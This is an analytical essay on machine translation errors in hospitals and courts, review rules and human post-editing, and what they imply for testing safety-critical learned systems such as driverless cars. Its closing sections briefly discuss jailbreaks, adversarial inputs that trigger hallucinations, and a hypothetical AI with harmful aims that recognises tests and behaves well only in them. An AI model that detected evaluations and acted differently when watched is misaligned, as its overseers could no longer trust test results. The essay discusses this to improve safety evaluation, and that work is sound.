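Courts are more likely to catch a translation error when both sides have lawyers. In 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and found drugs. The app's Spanish question literally meant something closer to "Can I look for the car?" Unlike Carlos, who had been alone with a tablet, the driver had a lawyer who could challenge the translation. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), after hearing from professional interpreters, a federal judge ruled that the driver had not validly consented and threw out the evidence.

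### What the rules require

Since 2024, a federal regulation has required American hospitals and other health services that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review some machine translations. Review is required when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, non-literal or technical. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

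A federal court has since struck down parts of the regulation concerning gender identity discrimination, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026), which describes the health department's notice of June 2026. The translation requirement was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in July 2026.

The department defines machine translation as text-based, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, so the review rule does not seem to cover a voice app like the one Feinberg and colleagues tested. However, a separate clause requires a qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs interpretation.

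Federal policy outside health care has become more favorable to machine translation. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on access to government services for people with limited English. The Justice Department's guidance that July encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with these people. Neither step repealed the hospital rule, which is based on a statute.

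The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help officials examine asylum applications as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for them, including human oversight. But it exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. A government might therefore argue that a program that translates an asylum seeker's statement is exempt, even though a single wrong pronoun in the translation can lose the case.

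An international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, describes the qualifications that post-editors need and calls for the finished text to be comparable to a human translation. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. A certificate shows that a company follows the process but does not measure how many dangerous errors its editors miss.

### When the alternative is no translation

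A strict review rule does little good if hospitals respond by giving patients instructions only in English. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Professional translators can finish in 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more often take several days, according to Martos and colleagues, and by then the patient has gone home.

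Patients then find their own solutions. The Spanish-speaking parents and other caregivers interviewed for *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* (2026) translated medical messages with software or asked their children to do it. A hospital that bans machine translation may therefore only shift its use to patients' homes, where nobody checks the output. Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 study, told Kurtzman that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

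That is probably right for Spanish, but none of these studies measured how much harm patients suffer when they get no translation, so the comparison is incomplete. The risks also differ because patients who receive a page of English know they can't read it and may ask for help, while those who receive a fluent but wrong translation may simply follow it.

Whether a hospital should use machine translation therefore depends largely on the language. Sections that Azure translated into Spanish had harmful errors no more often than those translated by professionals, so a hospital that withheld them would give up a useful service for very little extra safety. In Somali, 92% of Azure's sections had such errors, and patients might well have been better off with an English page and a phone call to an interpreter.

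Machine translation should also be compared with the human translations that patients actually get, which are far from perfect. Professional translators made errors that could affect care in 7% to 20% of sections in Seattle, and interpreters made clinically significant errors in 4.8% of Feinberg's passages. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, a small study from 2016, had already found that one of the professional translator's Spanish sentences could also have harmed patients.

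Some safeguards work for both kinds of translation. Khoong and colleagues advise doctors to avoid jargon, attach the English original with a warning, and have patients read the translation while they hear the instructions aloud. Taira and colleagues prefer to have an interpreter read out the English instructions and ask the patient to explain them back. A patient who replied that they would keep taking the kidney medicine would reveal the error, whichever kind of translation had caused it.

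### How well human review works

Someone who reads only one of the two languages cannot review a translation. The police who read Facebook's Hebrew translation could not, and neither can most doctors who paste instructions into a translator. Translating the result back into English by machine is an unreliable check. If a doctor writes "hold the medicine", meaning stop taking it, the translator might produce the Spanish for "keep the medicine". That Spanish might come back as "hold the medicine", and the doctor would conclude that the translation was correct.

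Results are encouraging when a qualified translator reviews the machine's draft. Brewster and colleagues had professional linguists correct GPT-4o's drafts, then compared the corrected versions with professional translations made from scratch. Evaluators preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and the professional translations 28.4% of the time. In Armenian, correction raised the overall score from 2.4 to 3.9, above the 3.6 for professional translations. Correcting a draft took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

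Linguists spent 3.9 minutes correcting each of GPT-4o's Somali drafts, compared with 21 minutes on a translation from scratch. GPT-4o's Somali was among its worst, so these drafts probably needed more correction than most. The corrected versions scored lower than the professional translations for completeness and fluency, but about the same in other respects. The linguists may have accepted too much of the draft, but the study was not designed to test this. In Armenian, where the drafts were equally poor, linguists spent 11.2 minutes on each and produced a better result.

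By a rough calculation from the Seattle figures, a reviewer would have to fix 62% of the machine's faulty sections in Chinese, 67% in Vietnamese and 86% in Somali, without adding any new errors, to match the professionals' error rate by section. In Popov and colleagues' study of English–Russian translation, one expert found about 65% of the severe errors that another had marked. By that standard, review might be good enough for Chinese and borderline for Vietnamese, but translating from scratch would make more sense for Somali. This may be too pessimistic, because obvious errors are easier to catch than the average severe error.

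Even careful reviewers disagree about what is acceptable. The eight radiologists in Heidelberg all read the same 30 translated reports, with the German beside them and no time limit. At least one radiologist rated 18 of the reports as poor or unusable, but two or more agreed on only eight of those. Only one radiologist objected to each of the other ten, so a clinic that had picked one of the eight reviewers at random would have had a seven in eight chance of missing the objection. Some of these ten objections may have been too harsh, since nobody determined who was right.

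Seibold and colleagues found much closer agreement in the radiologists' corrections. On average, the corrected versions had a BLEU score of 83 out of 100 when compared with each other. Part of that overlap is text that nobody changed, because the radiologists all edited the same draft. Still, it seems sensible to ask reviewers what they would change rather than for a score, particularly as automatic scores did not reliably identify the reports that needed attention.

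Editors at the translation company Translated spent an average of three seconds per word on machine output in 2017 and two in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Machine translation is almost a solved problem*. Marco Trombetti, who runs the company, expected the average to reach one second. He treats the fall as a sign of better translation, and it largely is, since a good draft needs less work. But a translator who reads about four words a second needs half a second per word to read the source and the translation once each, which leaves little time to look up a term or check a dose.

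At that speed, the reviewer may become what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at Google, calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance to prevent. No one knows whether this already happens in hospitals. None of the hospital studies planted dangerous errors in fluent translations and counted how many a reviewer with a normal workload caught, although such a test would be fairly cheap.

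## What the record implies for other safety-critical learned systems

Engineers already use systems that learned from data to drive cars, and they could use them to run a chemical plant or decide when to shut down a reactor. Someone who has to approve such a system might draw a lesson from translation:

1. Machine translation has had vast amounts of data, long investment and enormous use.
2. Translation systems still make rare but serious errors.
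3. Other learned systems resemble translation systems in the ways that matter.
4. So good average performance does not by itself justify trusting a learned system where a single error would be catastrophic.

Data is plentiful for English and German, for which Google had 2.2 billion sentence pairs in 2021, but not for Somali. The Somali errors in Seattle are therefore weak evidence of how systems perform with plentiful data. Errors in well-supported languages are better evidence, such as DeepL's mistaken "multiple sclerosis" in a German radiology report in January 2026.

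That example also supports the claim that serious errors persisted until at least early 2026. The evidence is thinner for the best models of late 2026. Tencent counted poor translations, not critical errors, and the largest direct counts of rare errors are from 2021. Serious errors very probably still occur, but the rate could be much lower than before.

The most doubtful premise is that other learned systems resemble translation systems. The conclusion that an average score is insufficient evidence of safety hardly depends on this premise, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a good average doesn't guarantee few rare errors. Raunak and colleagues found one, a network that had a higher BLEU score than another but made twice as many flagged errors. The more pessimistic claim that learned systems can't be safe does depend on the resemblance.

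### How many clean trials are enough

An obvious alternative to an average score is to test for the dangerous failure itself. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at the 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

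For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of the problem that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At the rates experts charged in *Beyond Prompts*, checking that many translations would cost about $14.7 million for one language pair. If one trial fails, the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than required, would still have a 26% chance of failing the three-million-trial test by bad luck.

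Some industries need far lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of airliners, which are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

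They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect of software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

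Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. The total running time needed to reach these estimates was 22 times the mean at the 40th failure and 70 times the mean at the 130th. Testers first fix the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining faults are rare, much like the rare items in Hutter's theory. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

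Besides test results, an engineer may have other evidence, such as the company's good record with similar products or a proof that the design has some property. Littlewood and Strigini thought these sources help only moderately. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12, which is far too low for an airliner. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. An engineer who needs a median life of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must essentially believe the system will meet that requirement before the test starts.

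*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, does similar arithmetic for driverless cars. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

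In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Derek Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that the time needed depends on the size of the fleet. But a company would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before it knew whether they were safe, and the test was supposed to inform that decision.

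The RAND calculation also leaves out all evidence except miles driven. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, showed how to combine road tests with earlier evidence about a car's design without being too optimistic. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, thinks this is more realistic, since nobody develops a car without taking precautions. But he adds that how confident people can be after safe driving still depends heavily on how confident they were before it. That earlier confidence is harder to justify for a large neural network, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows and there is less of a design to inspect.

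### Why new inputs void the bound

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose a translation system translates three million sentences of ordinary text without a critical error, and 300 of them are dosage instructions. The upper limit on the critical error rate is one in a million for text with the same mix of sentences. For dosage instructions alone it is 3/300, or 1%, and this is the limit that applies to a hospital that translates only dosage instructions.

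Such gaps are realistic. In Raunak and colleagues' tests, unit errors were at least a hundred times as common in artificial sentences that all contained units as in ordinary text.

Changing the system causes the same problem, because an upgrade can introduce new errors, as Tencent's did. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after every update, which would make it impossible to certify anything that changes monthly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a compromise for driverless cars that move to a new environment. They give the old miles partial weight and combine them with new miles and cautious assumptions about the car, but somebody still has to decide how similar the two environments are.

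Testers can also roughly estimate the chance of a kind of failure they did not anticipate. If 1,000 trials turn up 12 kinds of error that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next trial produces an entirely new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate uses kinds seen only once because they are the closest available evidence about kinds not seen at all. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this probability that stay valid however long a test runs. Its simulations draw repeatedly from 4,961 recorded sessions, so the true probability of an unseen failure is known. The method estimates how likely unseen kinds of failure are, but not how severe they would be.

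### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A tester needs three million trials only if each trial records just a pass or a fail. A language model also assigns a probability to every output, so a tester can measure how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict a model's behaviour across far more queries than they had tested.

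They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny one, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
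3. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line is straight, −ln p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Predicted highest elicitation probability |
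|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen at most two failures, yet the forecast is for a query that works about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

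That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but it would not satisfy an aviation regulator, particularly as the errors averaged 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because this is quick to compute. However, a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers, searched them for a keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

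In principle, the method could work for translation. A developer could measure the probability a system assigns to "Do take more than two tablets" even when it correctly writes "Do not". But the developer has to know which error to look for, and the small test has to include the kinds of sentences that cause it. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores won't reveal the risk. Jones and colleagues did not test queries that differed from those in the evaluation, or attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

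Later work measures rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable in the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. OpenAI instead simulates how people will use a model, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method loses resolution when events are rare enough.

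### Why other systems might do better

Developers trained translation systems for good average quality at low cost, using losses and scores that gave dangerous errors little or no extra weight. So the record mostly shows what happens to rare errors when hardly anybody works on them. When Raunak and colleagues worked on unit errors, they removed about 90% of them.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that learned systems, including driverless cars, still fail on rare and extreme events. It recommends that researchers build tests specifically for such events, simulating them where real ones are too scarce. It also points out that people handle such events badly, giving the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as examples. The translation record suggests that the recommendation is sound but hard to carry out, because researchers need to know which errors to test for. SALTED fixed errors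 in units only after somebody had noticed them.

Many translation errors also do little harm. A badly translated hotel review hardly affects its readers, so a developer has little reason to spend millions on removing the last few errors, whereas a car company whose car kills someone may lose its business. These incentives explain some of the difference one would expect between translation systems and cars. They are less reassuring for products that a hospital or factory builds on a general language model, because the developer trained that model mainly for other customers.

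Translation also differs from driving because correctness is partly a matter of judgment. Experts often disagree about which translation errors are severe, so some of the remaining errors are disputes that no system could settle. Whether a car hit a cyclist is much clearer, which makes a self-driving car easier to train and test. But writing "milli" for "micro" is plainly wrong, so disagreement among experts explains only some of the remaining translation errors.

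Perhaps the most important objection is that a safety-critical system need not depend on one network being right. Engineers can add a second system, restrict the conditions in which the first operates, and give it a safe way to stop.

As with programs that check translations, adding a second system helps less than it seems. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini of software built in several versions, found clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. The 1993 paper explains that the gain is limited, even if separate teams write the versions, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of those but only 0.01% of the rest, each version fails on about 0.11% of all inputs. If these failures were spread evenly across inputs, both versions would fail together on about one input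 in 830,000. Instead, they fail together on about one in 10,000, nearly always a hard one. Adding the second version therefore cuts failures about 11-fold, rather than the 900-fold expected from multiplying the two failure rates.

Restricting the conditions in which a system operates is more promising, because it keeps hard inputs out. For example, a hospital could let a system translate only sentences from an approved list. A safe fallback is also valuable, but a car will pull over, or a translation program will refuse and suggest an interpreter, only if the system gives some sign of trouble.

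### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and uses all three kinds of protection to some degree. In September 2026, it published crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated for a fleet with no deaths. The middle columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

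| Crashes, regardless of fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small number and may partly reflect luck, but the true average over that distance is unlikely to be more than about nine, far below 58. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach a conclusion. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. At least one death has occurred. According to *Data*, an article in a Tucson newspaper, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was struck by another car, whose driver fled.

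The figures have other limits. They leave out freeways and come from cities that get little snow. They combine many versions of the software, so they don't measure the safety of the current one. Human staff can advise a car remotely when a situation is confusing. Waymo also had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, and a crash doesn't count as serious if Waymo could not obtain the police report in time.

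Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new, sensor-filled cars with all others, including old cars and those with distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic braking works. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. That study greatly weakens the objection, although Waymo collaborated on it.

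The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also warned that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

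So a driving system that relies heavily on machine learning is considerably safer than the average human driver on the roads where it operates. This is strong evidence that rare errors need not keep such systems out of dangerous work.

Yet Waymo's cars also have a long tail of strange failures. In 2025, some stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. According to Waymo's recall document, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software has features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as school buses. The software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car on. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing.

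Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but most of the school bus violations happened after that, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Another failure followed in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car slowed down but drove into a flooded road without stopping. Waymo tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Its cars also entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, and the company stopped using freeways in May while it worked on a fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). In November, after a series of such incidents,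 California barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo halted freeway driving across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

This resembles translation in several respects. Excellent average results did not reveal the school bus problem, and at least one repair was incomplete. The problems with the flood and the closed lanes were discovered on public roads. Phil Koopman, a car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. The comparison is imperfect evidence about learning, however, because the school bus failure involved a feature that Waymo designed on purpose.

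The comparison with Waymo fails in other ways. American law requires Waymo to report its crashes, and people nearby can see a car in the wrong lane, but a patient whose instructions give the wrong dose in fluent Spanish may never find out why they became ill. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can update or restrict thousands of cars within hours. Regulators can also ban the cars from freeways while allowing them on city streets. Restricting a translation system to safe sentences is harder because the danger may lie in one ordinary word, such as "hold".

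The most important difference is that BLEU and MQM average the quality of wording, which is only loosely related to harm, while Waymo's figures average injuries. One car crash usually harms a few people at most, so a city that wants fewer injuries can reasonably accept some bizarre failures if the total falls. Such an average is good evidence when each harm is limited and harms are numerous enough to count. It is not enough for a system that could do more harm in a single failure than all its successes had prevented, because the average would not reflect that catastrophe until after it happened.

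### Random errors and targeted ones

All the calculations so far assume that the chance of a failure doesn't depend on how much harm it would cause. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and fails on ten of them, and that there are ten decisions where a failure would cause a disaster. If the failures are random, the chance of any disaster is about one in 10,000. If the failures fall on those ten dangerous decisions, all ten disasters happen. The failure rate is one in 100,000 in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which case applies.

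An attacker can search for an input that causes a failure and then use it repeatedly. In older translation systems, hallucinations were very rare on ordinary text, but when Agarwal and colleagues searched for an extra token that would cause one, they succeeded for up to 73% of their test sentences. Three million clean trials on ordinary text are therefore very weak evidence of safety against an attacker. The time it takes to find a failure and what the attacker can do with it matter more.

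A system's own aims could also concentrate failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that both jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safety training, and goal misgeneralization could make rare failures much more common in use. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads it to act differently in new conditions. In the worst case, a system with harmful aims could recognise tests and behave well in them. Each passed test would then be evidence only about behaviour in tests, and running more of them would not help. Engineers would need other evidence, such as an understanding of the network's internal workings, or limits on what the system can do regardless of its aims.

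The translation record is mainly evidence about random errors. The causes researchers have found include rare words, mismatched training pairs, bad search methods and missing context, none of which depends on how much harm an error would do. Google Translate mistranslated "hold" when a patient's kidneys were at stake, evidently because it handled a common word badly in its medical sense. Translation errors do cluster in difficult texts and smaller languages, and difficult texts are sometimes the dangerous ones, but the pattern would be much the same if no harm could result.

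The translation record contains some evidence about attackers, such as the experiments with instructions hidden in source texts, but almost none about systems with aims of their own. Neither mistranslated discharge instructions nor billions of harmless translations help predict whether a future AI system will deliberately fail at the worst moment, because a translation network trained to predict the next word had no evident reason to do so.
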